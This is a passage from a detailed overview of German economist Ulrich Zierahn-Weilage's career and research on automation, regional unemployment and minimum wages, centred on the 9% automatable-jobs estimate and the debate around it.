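# Ulrich Zierahn-Weilage: career and research on technology and work

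## Education, posts and collaborators

Ulrich Zierahn-Weilage is a German labour economist who studies how technology, trade and labour market rules change people's work. Since March 2026 he has been a full professor at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. He moved there in 2019 after seven years at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. His best-known result, from a 2016 paper with Melanie Arntz and Terry Gregory, is that an estimated 9% of jobs in OECD countries are highly automatable. A widely quoted study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had put the share for the United States at 47%.

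He published as Ulrich Zierahn until the early 2020s, and his articles from 2024 onwards carry the name Zierahn-Weilage. Library catalogues file both names under the newer form. For example, the EconBiz entry *Ulrich Zierahn-Weilage* lists the older name as an alternative spelling.

### From Kassel to Utrecht

Zierahn-Weilage studied economics at the University of Kassel and graduated in 2010. As a student he worked for the two economists who later supervised his doctorate, Jochen Michaelis in Kassel and Michael Bräuninger at the Hamburg Institute of International Economics (HWWI). The earliest paper listed in EconPapers' *Details about Ulrich Theodor Zierahn-Weilage* is a 2007 HWWI paper on the natural gas industry. He then published papers on Swedish labour market reform, Germany's renewable energy targets, and social norms about women's work. After graduating he took a research assistant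 post that Kassel and HWWI ran jointly, and wrote his dissertation there.

According to his World Bank author page, he started at ZEW in October 2012, received his doctorate from Kassel that November and became a Senior Researcher in October 2014. Utrecht University hired him in 2019 as assistant professor of economics and data analytics and later promoted him to associate professor. On 1 March 2026 he became Professor of Applied Economic Data Research Methods, and he plans to use machine learning and automated text analysis in his research there.

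In its advertisement, *Full Professor Applied Economic Data Research Methods*, Utrecht University asked for someone used to working with large and complex data from many sources, who could also raise outside money and explain results to policymakers. Raising money and advising policymakers are routine at an institute like ZEW. According to the university's appointment notice, *Ulrich Zierahn-Weilage appointed as professor Applied Economic Data Research Methods*, he brought in substantial third-party funding at ZEW and now leads work packages in two research projects under the European Union's Horizon programme. In one of them, SkiLMeeT, he and his Utrecht colleague Elena Fumagalli are responsible for data on labour and skills shortages.

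He remains a Research Associate of ZEW in Mannheim. His entry in RePEc, an international register of economists, lists his affiliations as 88% Utrecht, 10% ZEW and 1% each for HWWI and CESifo, a research network based in Munich (*Ulrich Theodor Zierahn-Weilage*).

### The dissertation on regional unemployment

His doctoral research was on regional unemployment, not automation. *Regional Labor Market Disparities* (Zierahn, 2012) examines how differences in unemployment between regions of the same country arise and why they persist. In June 2012 the unemployment rate was 1.1% in the Bavarian district of Eichstätt and 15.9% in Uckermark, in north-east Germany. Economists often explain such gaps between countries by differences in labour market institutions, but these hardly vary within one country. German districts that had high unemployment in 2001 generally still had high unemployment relative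 to other districts ten years later.

He started from the New Economic Geography, a body of theory that goes back to a 1991 model by Paul Krugman. The model has two regions, and shipping goods between them costs money. Manufacturing gets cheaper at large scale, so a firm does best to locate where most of its customers live. Workers move to where the firms are, and because workers are also customers, their arrival attracts more firms. Other forces work against this concentration, including demand from farmers, who don't move and still buy manufactured goods. When the attraction of the larger market is stronger, two regions that began alike become an industrial core and a periphery that has lost its industry.

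Krugman's model has no unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. Zierahn-Weilage replaced its labour market with one from Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984), in which employers cannot fully observe whether their staff are working or shirking. They therefore pay more than the market wage to make people want to keep their jobs. At that higher wage, firms hire fewer people than want work, and some stay unemployed. The extra pay needed depends on the region. Where jobs are scarce, the fear of losing one already prevents much of the shirking, so wages can be lower. Economists call this link between high unemployment and low wages the wage curve, and have observed it in many western countries.

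With the two parts combined, the location of firms determines who has work. The core has strong demand for labour, so it tends to have higher wages and lower unemployment than the periphery. Migration need not close this gap, because unemployed people who leave the periphery take their spending with them, which shrinks its market further and leads more firms to leave.

*Agglomeration, congestion, and regional unemployment disparities* (Zierahn, 2013) presents a version of the model that includes the costs of crowding. Crowding keeps industry from moving entirely to the core, so it can remain partially concentrated, with firms in both regions but more in one. Zierahn found that the size and stability of the unemployment gap depend on labour market frictions, meaning how strongly wage setting keeps the market from clearing. Frictions that all regions of a country share can therefore still make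 those regions diverge in this model.

In another chapter he added commuting costs within cities, and the core could then have either more or less unemployment than the periphery, depending on the conditions. The model allows both outcomes, so he looked for evidence in German reunification, which suddenly enlarged the market that firms near the old border could reach. He compared wages, unemployment and employment in border regions with those elsewhere, before and after reunification. Access to markets did matter, but the opening of the border also brought in migrants and commuters, so the effect of the extra customers is hard to separate from that of the extra workers. ZEW's *Dr. Ulrich Zierahn-Weilage* lists several prizes for his regional research, including a 2013 award for the best dissertation.

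### ZEW and its commissions

Zierahn-Weilage joined the department "Labour Markets, Human Resources and Social Policy" at ZEW, the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research. ZEW belongs to the Leibniz Association, a group of publicly funded German research institutes. Holger Bonin, the department's head at the time, led it from 2007 to 2016 and also held a chair in Kassel from 2012, according to IHS's *CV Holger Bonin*. The department is now called the research unit "Labour Markets and Social Insurance" and is led by Nicolas Ziebarth, an economist who came from Cornell University in 2022.

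Institutes of this kind write expert reports for ministries and other clients alongside their academic papers, and these reports did much to shape his choice of subjects. EconPapers lists five by him between 2013 and 2018. The first dealt with the working conditions of older people in strenuous occupations. The 2015 report applied Frey and Osborne's study to Germany, and later ones covered robots and employment, training needs in the digital transformation, and the effects of digitalisation on employment and wages. No title on his list from before 2015 concerns automation. A year after the German report, the OECD published the comparison across its member countries that made his name. He was already working on technological change and offshoring in 2014, so his interest in the topic did not come only from clients. But he first encountered the question of how many jobs machines could do as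 a policy question, and he first answered it in an expert report.

His other line of work, on minimum wages, also drew on public funding. *When the Minimum Wage Really Bites Hard* (Gregory and Zierahn, 2020), published in its final version in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2022, built on an evaluation of the minimum wage in the German roofing industry financed by the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. Roofers got a minimum wage in 1997 and some comparable building trades did not, so pay in those trades indicates what roofers would have earned without it. In East Germany the minimum rose until it equalled the median roofer's wage, against an OECD average of about half the median, while the industry's revenues were falling. Between 1997 and 2008 the policy raised the real wages of lower-paid roofers by up to 5 or 6%, with gains reaching as far as the 60th percentile, but the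 best-paid roofers, most of them highly skilled, unexpectedly lost up to 5% in real terms. Gregory and Zierahn attribute this to two adjustments. Firms replaced low-skilled workers, who had become more expensive, with medium-skilled ones, and they needed less labour overall because higher costs raised prices and reduced orders. For medium-skilled workers the first adjustment outweighed the second. Highly skilled roofers, such as the master craftsmen who run the firms, are not substitutes for low-skilled workers, so only the fall in demand affected them. Fewer highly skilled people then entered the trade. In West Germany, where the minimum was low relative to normal pay, Gregory and Zierahn found no large adjustments of this kind, so the result is a warning about very high minimum wages in a downturn and provides little evidence about moderate ones. In a later working paper with Angelika Ganserer,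 they report that minimum wages in German industries also increased the share of people working for themselves without employees by up to 8.1 percentage points.

### Four collaborators

Zierahn-Weilage has co-authored most of his research on technology with a small group of people, nearly all of whom he met through Mannheim or Utrecht.

Melanie Arntz came to ZEW as a doctoral student in 2002 and stayed for 22 years, eventually becoming deputy head of the labour markets unit. Like Zierahn-Weilage, she began with regional labour markets, according to IAB-Forum's *The art of balance*, and she now studies digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace. She has been Vice Director of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg since January 2025, and ZEW describes the post as linked to a professorship at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg. She and Zierahn-Weilage worked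 together on the 9% estimate, the research on new technology in German firms, and a study published in 2025 on whether computers helped workers whose parents had little education.

Terry Gregory is a co-author in almost every line of Zierahn-Weilage's work: the 9% estimate, employment in Europe, German firms and the roofers. Gregory is now at the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER) and, according to his profile there, has also worked as a data scientist for the retail group REWE. Like Zierahn-Weilage, he has kept a position at ZEW.

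Anna Salomons is a professor at Tilburg University and holds an endowed chair at Utrecht, according to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. Anna Salomons*. She, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage wrote the study of how technology affected employment in Europe between 1999 and 2010. Its first version came out in 2016 in the working paper series of both ZEW and Utrecht's School of Economics, so Zierahn-Weilage had been working with Utrecht for at least three years when he took a job there.

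Zierahn-Weilage and Salomons jointly supervised the doctoral dissertation of Cäcilia vom Baur, who earlier published as Cäcilia Lipowski. She wrote it at ZEW and completed it in August 2024. The Leibniz Association gave it the prize for the year's best thesis in the humanities and social sciences, according to ZEW's *Leibniz Dissertation Award for Cäcilia vom Baur*. Since April 2026 she has been a professor of organizational economics at Goethe University Frankfurt. She co-authored the study on computers and parental background, and is investigating with Zierahn-Weilage and Salomons how German vocational training changes when new technologies arrive.

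### Tasks and routine tasks

A common way of describing work connects the research on technology. Economists in this field treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which are the individual activities a worker performs.

A clerk in a bank branch counts cash, enters transfers, checks that forms are complete, talks couples through their first mortgage and calms customers whose cards the machine has kept. Entering a transfer is a routine task because it follows explicit rules, such as moving the money if the account number is valid and the balance is sufficient. A programmer can write such rules down, and banks did so long ago. "Routine" here means that a task follows such rules, not that it is dull or frequent. Mortgage advice is non-routine even if the clerk gives it every afternoon, because nobody has a complete list of rules for working out what a nervous couple can afford and what they have left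 unsaid.

A cash dispenser or an online form takes over only some of a bank clerk's tasks. What happens to the job then depends on whether the bank needs its staff to give more advice, now that transfers cost it almost nothing, and whether this clerk can give it. In their European study, summarised on Utrecht University's page *Prof. dr. Ulrich Zierahn-Weilage*, Zierahn-Weilage and his co-authors therefore start with digital technology displacing people from routine tasks, then count the jobs that arise elsewhere because demand for products grows.

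The boundary between routine and non-routine tasks moves as technology improves. Software that learns from examples can do tasks for which no one wrote down the rules, so the term "routine" fits the abilities of older computers better than those of the newest systems. The mix of tasks also differs between people with the same job title. A clerk in a small branch may spend most of the day giving advice and a clerk in a processing centre almost none of it, but occupational statistics count both as bank clerks.

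## The estimate that 9% of jobs are highly automatable, 2015 to 2018

In 2013, Frey and Osborne, both at Oxford University, published estimates of which jobs machines could do in *The Future of Employment*. Zierahn-Weilage and his co-authors redistributed those estimates among individual workers instead of asking engineers themselves, so their 9% figure depends on how Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%.

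### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne studied 702 occupations using O*NET, a US government database that describes the work done in each. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they and a group of machine learning researchers labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most sure about as automatable (1) or not (0). They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, provided that enough data existed.

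Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to estimate values for the other 632 occupations. They expected three kinds of work to remain hard to automate for another decade or two: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence. They called these engineering bottlenecks and chose nine O*NET attributes to represent them, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and persuasion. They trained the model on the 70 labelled occupations to relate the labels to the nine attributes, then used it to calculate a probability for each of the 702. Dishwashing, for example, needs less social intelligence than public relations, so it is easier to automate in that respect.

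To check the model, they fitted it to a random half of the labelled occupations and predicted the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times with different halves. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The labels evidently followed a consistent pattern, but this check can't show whether the labels were right.

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 70% as high risk, and 47% of US employees worked in one. Another 19% were at medium risk and 33% at low risk. They expected the high-risk occupations to become automatable within "perhaps a decade or two", but did not forecast how many people would be employed.

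### The German report of 2015

Germany's labour ministry wanted to know what Frey and Osborne's study meant for Germany. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) answered in two ways in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*. In the occupation-based approach, they assigned German workers the automation probabilities of the matching US occupations. Because the two countries classify occupations differently, some German occupations could match several US ones, and they divided the workers in those occupations evenly among the possible matches. They estimated that 42% of German employees were at high risk, compared with 49% in the United States, where they used slightly different employment data from Frey and Osborne.

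Their second method estimated automatability from the tasks each worker reported, and the shares of highly automatable jobs fell to 12% in Germany and 9% in the United States. The well-known 9% figure first appeared here, in April 2015.

Bonin and colleagues also explained that an automatability of 98% is the probability that the Oxford experts would have called the occupation automatable, not the probability that the people in it will lose their jobs.

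### From occupations to individual workers

The OECD then commissioned the same analysis for 21 countries. By that time, other economists had applied the Oxford values to Finland, where they estimated that 35% of jobs were at risk, and to Germany, where one bank's study put the share at 59%. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that such studies assume everyone with the same job title does the same work, in every country.

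Their alternative used PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report how often they do listed tasks. Arntz and colleagues converted these answers into shares of working time. They coded "less than once a week" as 1/7 and "less than once a month" as 1/30, then divided each value by the sum of that worker's values. The conversion is rough because someone who fills in forms for five minutes every day gets the same starting value as someone who does it all day.

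They next had to link each American in the survey to one of Frey and Osborne's values. PIAAC sorts workers into only about 40 broad occupational groups, so each respondent could belong to any of several of the 702 occupations. Arntz and colleagues copied each respondent once for every possible value and gave the copies equal weights that added up to one. Then they alternated between two steps:

1. A regression estimates how automatability depends on a worker's tasks and other characteristics, with each copy counting according to its weight.
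2. The regression predicts a single automatability for each respondent, and the copies whose values lie closer to this prediction gain weight at the expense of the others.

They repeated the steps until the weights stopped changing. The new weight of copy *j* is f(ŷ − yⱼ) divided by the sum of this expression over all copies of the same respondent. Here yⱼ is the copy's value, ŷ is the prediction, and f is the height of the standard bell curve, which peaks at zero.

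Suppose a respondent has two possible values, 0.9 and 0.3, each with a weight of 0.50, and the regression predicts 0.4. The values miss the prediction by 0.5 and 0.1, where the bell curve's heights are about 0.352 and 0.397. Dividing each height by their sum gives new weights of 0.47 and 0.53, so the value nearer the prediction gains only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, this formula cannot move the weights of two copies beyond 0.62 and 0.38, even if the prediction matches one exactly and misses the other by the full length of the scale. Most of the uncertainty about a respondent's true occupation therefore remains at the end.

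Finally, Arntz and colleagues used the regression fitted to American data to predict how automatable workers' jobs were in the other 20 countries. This assumes that a given mix of tasks is equally automatable everywhere, so the predictions can differ between countries only because workers differ in their tasks or in the other characteristics in the regression.

### What they found

In the United States, 9% of workers had jobs with an automatability of at least 70%, which was also the average across the 21 countries. The share was among the highest in Germany and Austria, at 12%, and lowest in Korea and Estonia, at 6%. The mix of industries explained little of the difference between countries. Austrians did less automatable work than Americans with the same education, but Austria's share was higher because more Austrians had low or medium qualifications. Shares also tended to be lower in countries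 where jobs involved more communication. They tended to be lower where firms had invested more in information technology too, so a low share can mean that machines have already taken over the tasks that are easy to automate.

The differences within countries were much larger. In the United States, 44% of people who had not gone beyond lower secondary school were at high risk, compared with 19% of those who had finished upper secondary school and about 1% of university graduates. Germany's figures were similar, at 50%, 17% and 3% or less. Risk also fell as income rose, and was close to zero for the best-paid quarter of workers in almost every country.

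Arntz and colleagues used two occupations to explain the gap between their estimate of 9% and Frey and Osborne's 47%. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks an automatability of 98%, yet only 24% of these clerks do neither group work nor face-to-face work. They gave retail salespeople 92%, yet only 4% of these salespeople do neither. These figures show that most people in both occupations work with others, but not that this work is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had already concluded that jobs such as those of cashiers, rental clerks and telemarketers involve dealing with people but do not require much social intelligence. In Arntz and colleagues' own regression, more time spent selling is associated with higher automatability.

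A short journal version, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), followed a year later. It reported that the share of US jobs at high risk drops from 38% to 9% once one allows for differences within occupations. The starting point is 38% rather than Frey and Osborne's 47%, most likely because Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage recalculated the occupation-based figure with PIAAC. In the OECD paper, they had done this by giving each respondent all of Frey and Osborne's values possible for the broad occupational group, with equal weights, whereas Frey and Osborne had used the actual number of employees in each of the 702 occupations. Comparing 9% with 38% is fairer, since both figures come from the same people. About 9 percentage points of the gap between 47% and 9% have nothing to do with tasks.

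### Why a job at risk is not a job lost

Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even the 9% as a forecast of unemployment. Firms adopt technology slowly, because a machine has to be cheaper than the worker, someone has to know how to run it, and the law has to settle questions such as who pays when a driverless car crashes. They cited a consultancy's forecast that only 10% of vehicles would be driverless by 2035. Customers may also prefer human workers, such as nurses. The three gave waiters as another example in the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?*.

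Workers can also move to other tasks within the same job. Earlier research on computers had found that much of the adjustment happened this way, as people shifted time from routine tasks to tasks that complement the machines. Technology also creates work, because someone has to build it and because lower prices increase sales. Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, for example, found net job growth in Europe.

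These arguments would apply just as well to a share of 47% as to one of 9%, and they are based on experience with technologies that mostly took over routine tasks.

Two years later, Zierahn-Weilage and four colleagues set out the political conclusions in *No need for automation angst but automation policies* (Arnold, Arntz and colleagues, 2018). They expected large shifts between jobs but no large fall in their total number. They thought the pressure, which in the preceding decades had fallen on workers with medium qualifications, was now moving to the low-skilled and would increase inequality. Low-skilled workers see less need for further training than others do, so Zierahn-Weilage and his colleagues called for public training programmes that start while people still have a job. They also called for social policy to support those whom training would not help, but conceded that research on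 what would work was lacking. Finally, they questioned whether governments should tax income from capital more lightly than wages, since wages are more likely to be spent locally and create jobs there.

### How well the estimate holds up

Arntz and colleagues acknowledged that their figure still relies on the judgements of the Oxford experts, and they thought experts tend to overestimate what machines can do. Errors in the experts' 70 labels would also make the estimates fitted to them wrong.

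A less obvious problem is that the regression's predictions lie closer to the average than the values it is fitted to. Suppose that, of the workers who give the same survey answers, half are in occupations with an automatability of 95% and half in occupations with 35%. The occupation-based approach puts half of them at high risk. The regression assigns them all about 65% because their answers are the same, so none of them exceeds the 70% threshold for high risk. Their average automatability doesn't change. In a regression of this kind, the average prediction always equals the average of the values it is fitted to, so the task-based approach hardly changes the average automatability of American jobs. It moves individual jobs towards the middle, and Arntz and colleagues did find fewer jobs at both extremes.

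The survey answers distinguish poorly between occupations, which makes the predictions bunch together. Bonin and colleagues reported that their reweighting helped only a little, because people in supposedly safe and supposedly threatened occupations described rather similar tasks. They considered it a central result that workers in "threatened" occupations also do tasks that are hard for machines. The similarity could equally mean that the questionnaire doesn't capture the differences between these occupations, since PIAAC, as they noted, mostly covers tasks that are difficult to program.

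Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth of the consultancy PwC tested this in *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017). They first reproduced the distribution that Arntz and colleagues had found for the United States, then varied the characteristics in the regression. The better the model predicted the Oxford values, the more jobs scored above 70%, and they concluded that the low share was an artefact of the method. Their own algorithm, applied to the same survey, put 38% of jobs at high risk in the United States, 35% in Germany, 30% in the United Kingdom and 21% in Japan.

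This is good evidence that the 9% estimate is sensitive to the choice of model, but it doesn't show that 38% is correct. The Oxford values differ only between occupations, so a model that predicted them perfectly would give every bookkeeper the same value, just as the occupation-based approach does. Nobody in this debate had data on how automatable the jobs of two bookkeepers with different tasks are, so a better fit to the Oxford values can't show which estimate is right.

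The label "task-based" also somewhat overstates the role of tasks in the estimate. Besides tasks, the regression of Arntz and colleagues includes education, income, age, gender and test scores. Its published coefficients imply that if a worker with little schooling has an automatability of 70%, a university graduate with the same tasks and other characteristics has about 59%. Whether a machine can do the work doesn't depend on the worker's education, but education may stand in for tasks that the survey doesn't cover, which would justify including it.

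The OECD published a second estimate in March 2018, in Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*. They again started from the Oxford experts' assessment and PIAAC, this time for 32 countries, but chose survey questions that match the experts' bottlenecks more closely. They also fitted their model to Canadian respondents, for whom much finer occupational codes exist, as Quintini explained in a 2019 presentation, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*. They found that 14% of jobs were highly automatable and a further 32% had a risk of between 50 and 70%. Finer codes thus raised the share of highly automatable jobs but left it far below 47%. The second group matters as much as the first, because small changes to a model can move many of these jobs above 70%.

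Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, responded to both re-estimates for policymakers who found it hard to make sense of 47%, 9% and 14%. Frey later objected in the New Statesman that the OECD had not published enough data to show that differences within occupations account for the gap. The 2016 paper plots the occupation-based and task-based results for the United States side by side, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from differences in tasks and how much comes from the regression, so Frey's criticism is fair on this point.

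Zierahn-Weilage and his colleagues stood by the 9% estimate in their 2018 essay, a year after PwC's criticism, and explained it by saying that workers specialise in niches that machines can't fill. Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes gave them some support, using a different method to find that 15% of German jobs were at risk, close to the 12% that Arntz and colleagues had estimated. In a German survey, 13% of employees thought a machine was likely to replace them in their job, though workers' expectations are weak evidence of what technology can do. On balance, Arntz and colleagues were right that treating whole occupations as automatable overstates the risk. The 9% figure is much less certain, and is probably too low even if one accepts the Oxford labels.

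### What AI has changed

The Oxford labels date from before large language models, and computers have since made considerable progress on two of the three bottlenecks. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote that a computer would need a human-like store of knowledge to make a subtle joke. They also noted that chat programs kept failing to convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human. Language models now write jokes, songs, reports and software, and hold conversations that people can easily mistake for human ones. Frey and Osborne did expect algorithms to eventually write better programs than people. Robots still have difficulty handling irregular objects in a cluttered home.

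The 2016 regression looks dated for the same reason. Measured per share of working time, the tasks that lower a worker's automatability most are presenting, reading books, influencing people, programming, reading professional publications and writing articles. Language models can now do a large part of several of these. Using one's fingers or hands raises automatability in the regression. The OECD has since returned to expert judgment, surveying AI specialists for *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* about some 100 separate skills and abilities instead of whole occupations.

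The ranking by education has also changed. In the 2016 estimates, the least educated workers faced by far the highest risk of automation, whereas in estimates from 2025 and 2026, highly educated workers are the most exposed to AI. The two measures differ, because exposure usually counts tasks that AI could do or speed up, and a lawyer can be highly exposed without being replaceable. Even so, the 2018 essay's expectation that the pressure would fall mainly on low-skilled workers relied on a view of what machines can do that no longer holds.

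## What technology did to employment in Europe and in German firms

The 9% estimate measured how many jobs machines could do, but not how many jobs would remain once firms had bought the machines. To find that out, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2016) used employment data instead of experts' opinions. In *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, they estimated how the automation of routine tasks changed the demand for labour in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

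The raw data suggest that something offset the losses. *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2019), a later version of the study, counts clerks and machine operators as routine workers. They made up 22% of employment in the average region, and their share of European employment fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Yet regions that started with many routine jobs did not lose employment overall compared with other regions. They did worse in tradable industries, which can sell to customers elsewhere and include manufacturing, banking, transport and business services. For each extra percentage point of routine jobs at the start, employment in these industries fell by 0.12 to 0.24% a year, though the lower figure is not statistically significant. In non-tradable industries such as shops, restaurants, construction and hospitals, it rose by 0.18 to 0.27% a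 year. Comparing regions can't give a total for Europe, because regions sell to each other and what happens in one affects the rest, so the three economists needed a model to estimate it.

### How automation can both destroy and create jobs

Take an insurance company whose clerks enter claims by hand. Three things happen in the model when software for this work gets cheaper:

1. The company lets the software enter the claims and employs fewer clerks. This is the displacement effect.
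2. Its costs fall, so it lowers its premiums and sells more policies, both at home and in other regions. It needs more staff to handle them, which is the product demand effect.
3. The higher sales bring more income to the people who work for the company or own it. They spend part of it locally, and restaurants and builders hire more people. Gregory and colleagues call this a spillover.

In the 2019 version, the change in a region's demand for labour, at unchanged wages, is

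(1 − κ) × ρ × s × T × [1 − σ − σ × N/T]

Here T and N are the numbers of jobs in tradable and non-tradable industries, and s is the routine share of the tradable jobs. Labour's share of the cost of doing a task is κ, and ρ is the yearly change in the cost of machines for routine tasks relative to other machines. A region's tradable sales rise by σ percent when their price falls by 1%. The three terms in the square brackets are the displacement effect, the product demand effect and the spillover. Because machines for routine tasks get cheaper, ρ is negative, so the first term reduces the demand for labour and the other two increase it.

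Nobody has data on what machines for particular tasks cost, so Gregory and colleagues inferred the fall in cost from employment. They compared occupations within the tradable industries of 142 regions, allowing for changes in output, production costs and wages. Employment in routine occupations grew 2.8% a year more slowly than in other occupations. The same regression implies that labour's share, κ, is about 0.69. This is close to the usual estimate of two-thirds, which is reassuring because the method did not force the two to match.

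They estimated σ from the relation between costs and output in 180 regions. A simple correlation would be misleading because a boom can raise both a region's output and its costs. They therefore used only the cost changes predicted by national trends and each region's initial mix of industries. For example, if costs fall in a country's car industry, the predicted fall is largest in regions where many people build cars. Their preferred estimate of σ is 1.5, which means that a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.5%.

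They derived the spillover, rather than estimating it directly, by assuming that people spend a fixed share of their income on non-tradable goods and services and that employment in those industries grows in step with the spending.

### Why it matters who gets the profits

Some of the gains from automation go to the owners of firms, and there were no adequate data on where in Europe those owners live. Gregory and colleagues therefore worked out two extreme cases. In one, all profits are income for people in the region where the firm produces. In the other, all profits leave the EU and only wages are spent locally.

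The formula determines the relative sizes of the three effects. Routine workers hold 33% of tradable jobs, 13% of non-tradable jobs and 22% of all jobs, which implies that tradable industries provide about 45% of employment. The results below are approximate, are given for every 100 jobs displaced, and use that share and a σ of 1.5. The second case also assumes that routine and other jobs in tradable industries pay the same.

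| Change in labour demand | Profits stay in the region | Profits leave the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −100 | −100 |
| Product demand effect | +150 | +150 |
| Spillover to local services | +180 | +60 |
| Net change | +230 | +110 |

The net gain is about half as large when the profits leave Europe, as Gregory and colleagues also report. Their baseline is the case in which profits stay, because they find it implausible that none return to Europe. The actual gain is probably somewhere between the two estimates, since even owners who live near the factory may save much of what they earn instead of spending it at local businesses such as restaurants.

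The largest positive number in the baseline therefore relies most on assumption. The second case instead depends heavily on σ. If σ were below 1, the extra sales would not make up for the displaced jobs, wage income in the tradable industries would fall, and the net effect would be negative. An alternative way of predicting costs gave a σ below 1.5, but Gregory and colleagues consider it less reliable.

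Another reason to doubt that 1.5 is right for Europe as a whole is that it measures how customers respond when one region becomes cheaper than others, which includes customers switching from those other regions. If prices fell equally everywhere, customers would have no reason to switch. Households in the model spend a fixed share of their income on tradable goods, so at given incomes a 1% price cut everywhere would raise sales by only about 1%. The formula applies 1.5 to each region and adds up the results, so it may count some sales as new when they only moved from one region to another.

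### From 11.6 million jobs to the published article

In the first version of this research, from 2016, Gregory and colleagues produced the estimate that people quote, which is that automation had raised the demand for labour by up to 11.6 million jobs, almost half of the total growth in employment over the period. The size of the gain depended almost entirely on whether owners spent their profits locally. If only wages were spent locally, it shrank to 1.9 million jobs.

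The 2016 model also assumed that wages do not react when firms want more workers, so firms can fill every additional job. Gregory and colleagues defended this on the grounds that European wages are rigid, though they noted that wages seemed to have become more responsive since 2008. They dropped the assumption in the 2019 version. There, wages rise when demand for workers rises, so employment grows by less than demand. How much less depends on how readily people take up work when pay rises, for which they used an estimate from other research. They also changed how they measured routine work and predicted regional output, and added wages to the main regression. These changes together narrowed the gap between the two cases from a factor of six to a factor of two.

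*Racing With or Against the Machine?* came out online in October 2021 and in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in April 2022, with the new subtitle "Evidence on the Role of Trade in Europe". It concentrates on trade between regions, the part of the model where double counting is most likely. It still finds strong displacement but net growth in employment, with the size of the gain depending on how its proceeds are distributed. The figure of 11.6 million comes from an earlier model that Zierahn-Weilage and his co-authors have since replaced.

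The model assumes that non-tradable industries use no machines, so a supermarket that installs self-service tills displaces no workers in it. It also doesn't follow individual workers, and a net gain in jobs may not help a 55-year-old clerk if the new jobs are in restaurants. Because the model identifies technology only by the slower growth of routine occupations, its estimates can include the effects of anything else that shrinks those occupations, such as moving clerical work abroad. Gregory and colleagues cite earlier research that found little overlap between the effects of trade with China and those of automation, but that covers only one kind of foreign competition.

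### Asking firms what they use

Asking firms directly which technology they have avoids this last problem. ZEW and the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) did so between March and May 2016, in telephone interviews with managers at 2,032 German workplaces. *De-Routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Arntz, Genz and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, which covered manufacturing and services and businesses of all sizes. Of those contacted, 31.5% took part. Each workplace counts as a firm, even if it belongs to a larger company.

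The interviewers described three levels of technology, and managers estimated what share of their equipment belonged to each, in 2016 and five years earlier:

- Manual technology needs people to do most of the work, as with drills, vehicles, telephones and fax machines.
- Digital technology involves people only indirectly. Examples are computers, electronic tills and industrial robots.
- Frontier technologies carry out work largely on their own, as in smart factories, where machines are connected and control themselves. The office examples were big data analysis, cloud computing and online marketplaces.

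Robots, the focus of many public discussions of automation, count as older technology under this classification, and a shop that sells through Amazon is using frontier technology. The frontier group includes artificial intelligence and many ordinary technologies, and everything in it predates today's language models.

Arntz and colleagues sorted firms by the level of technology in which they had invested most between 2011 and 2016. Only 7.9% had invested mainly in frontier technologies, and these firms employed about a tenth of the workers. Another 48% had invested mainly in digital technology, and the remaining 44% in manual technology or in none. In the average firm, frontier technologies rose from 6.9% to 10.5% of the value of equipment. These values are approximate because managers gave only percentages, and the researchers estimated the total value of each firm's equipment from another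 survey.

Manufacturers were about 25 percentage points less likely than service firms to have invested mainly in digital or frontier technology. According to its title, a 2016 IAB report listed by RePEc had also found service providers ahead. Firms with many routine workers were more likely to modernise, as one would expect if they hoped to replace those workers. But routine work did not predict which firms chose frontier over digital technology. The best predictor of that choice was fast internet. Firms close enough to an access point were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose frontier technology.

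In 2018 the IAB report team published an expert report on how digitalisation would affect employment, unemployment and wages. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage followed it in 2019 with an English-language paper on the macroeconomic consequences.

### Which firms account for the decline in routine work

For the 2024 study, Arntz and colleagues linked the survey to the social security records of all 318,316 people in regular employment at these firms. The records list each person's occupation, so the researchers could see how each firm's workforce changed between 2011 and 2016. They kept the 1,660 firms that existed throughout that period and had complete information.

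Routine occupations' share of employment fell by 2.4 percentage points in those five years. The share of non-routine cognitive occupations, such as engineering and management, rose by 1.8 points, and that of non-routine manual occupations rose by 0.6. The routine share fell most in frontier adopters and somewhat less in digital adopters. It also seems to have fallen in firms that had adopted neither, though that decline is not statistically significant. Arntz and colleagues suggest outsourcing, offshoring and changes in what consumers buy as possible reasons. These are also hard to separate from technology in the European study.

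Arntz and colleagues tested whether firms bought frontier technology and then cut routine jobs by splitting the change in the share of routine jobs into three parts. The first is the change in the average firm, counting small and large firms equally. The second comes from differences between the three groups of adopters, such as one group growing faster than the others. The third comes from differences between firms in the same group.

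The share of routine workers can rise in the average firm while falling across the whole workforce. Suppose two frontier adopters both start with 40% routine workers. One has 900 employees and cuts the share to 36%, and the other has 100 employees and raises it to 46%. The average of the two firms' shares rises to 41%, but the share among all 1,000 workers falls to 37%.

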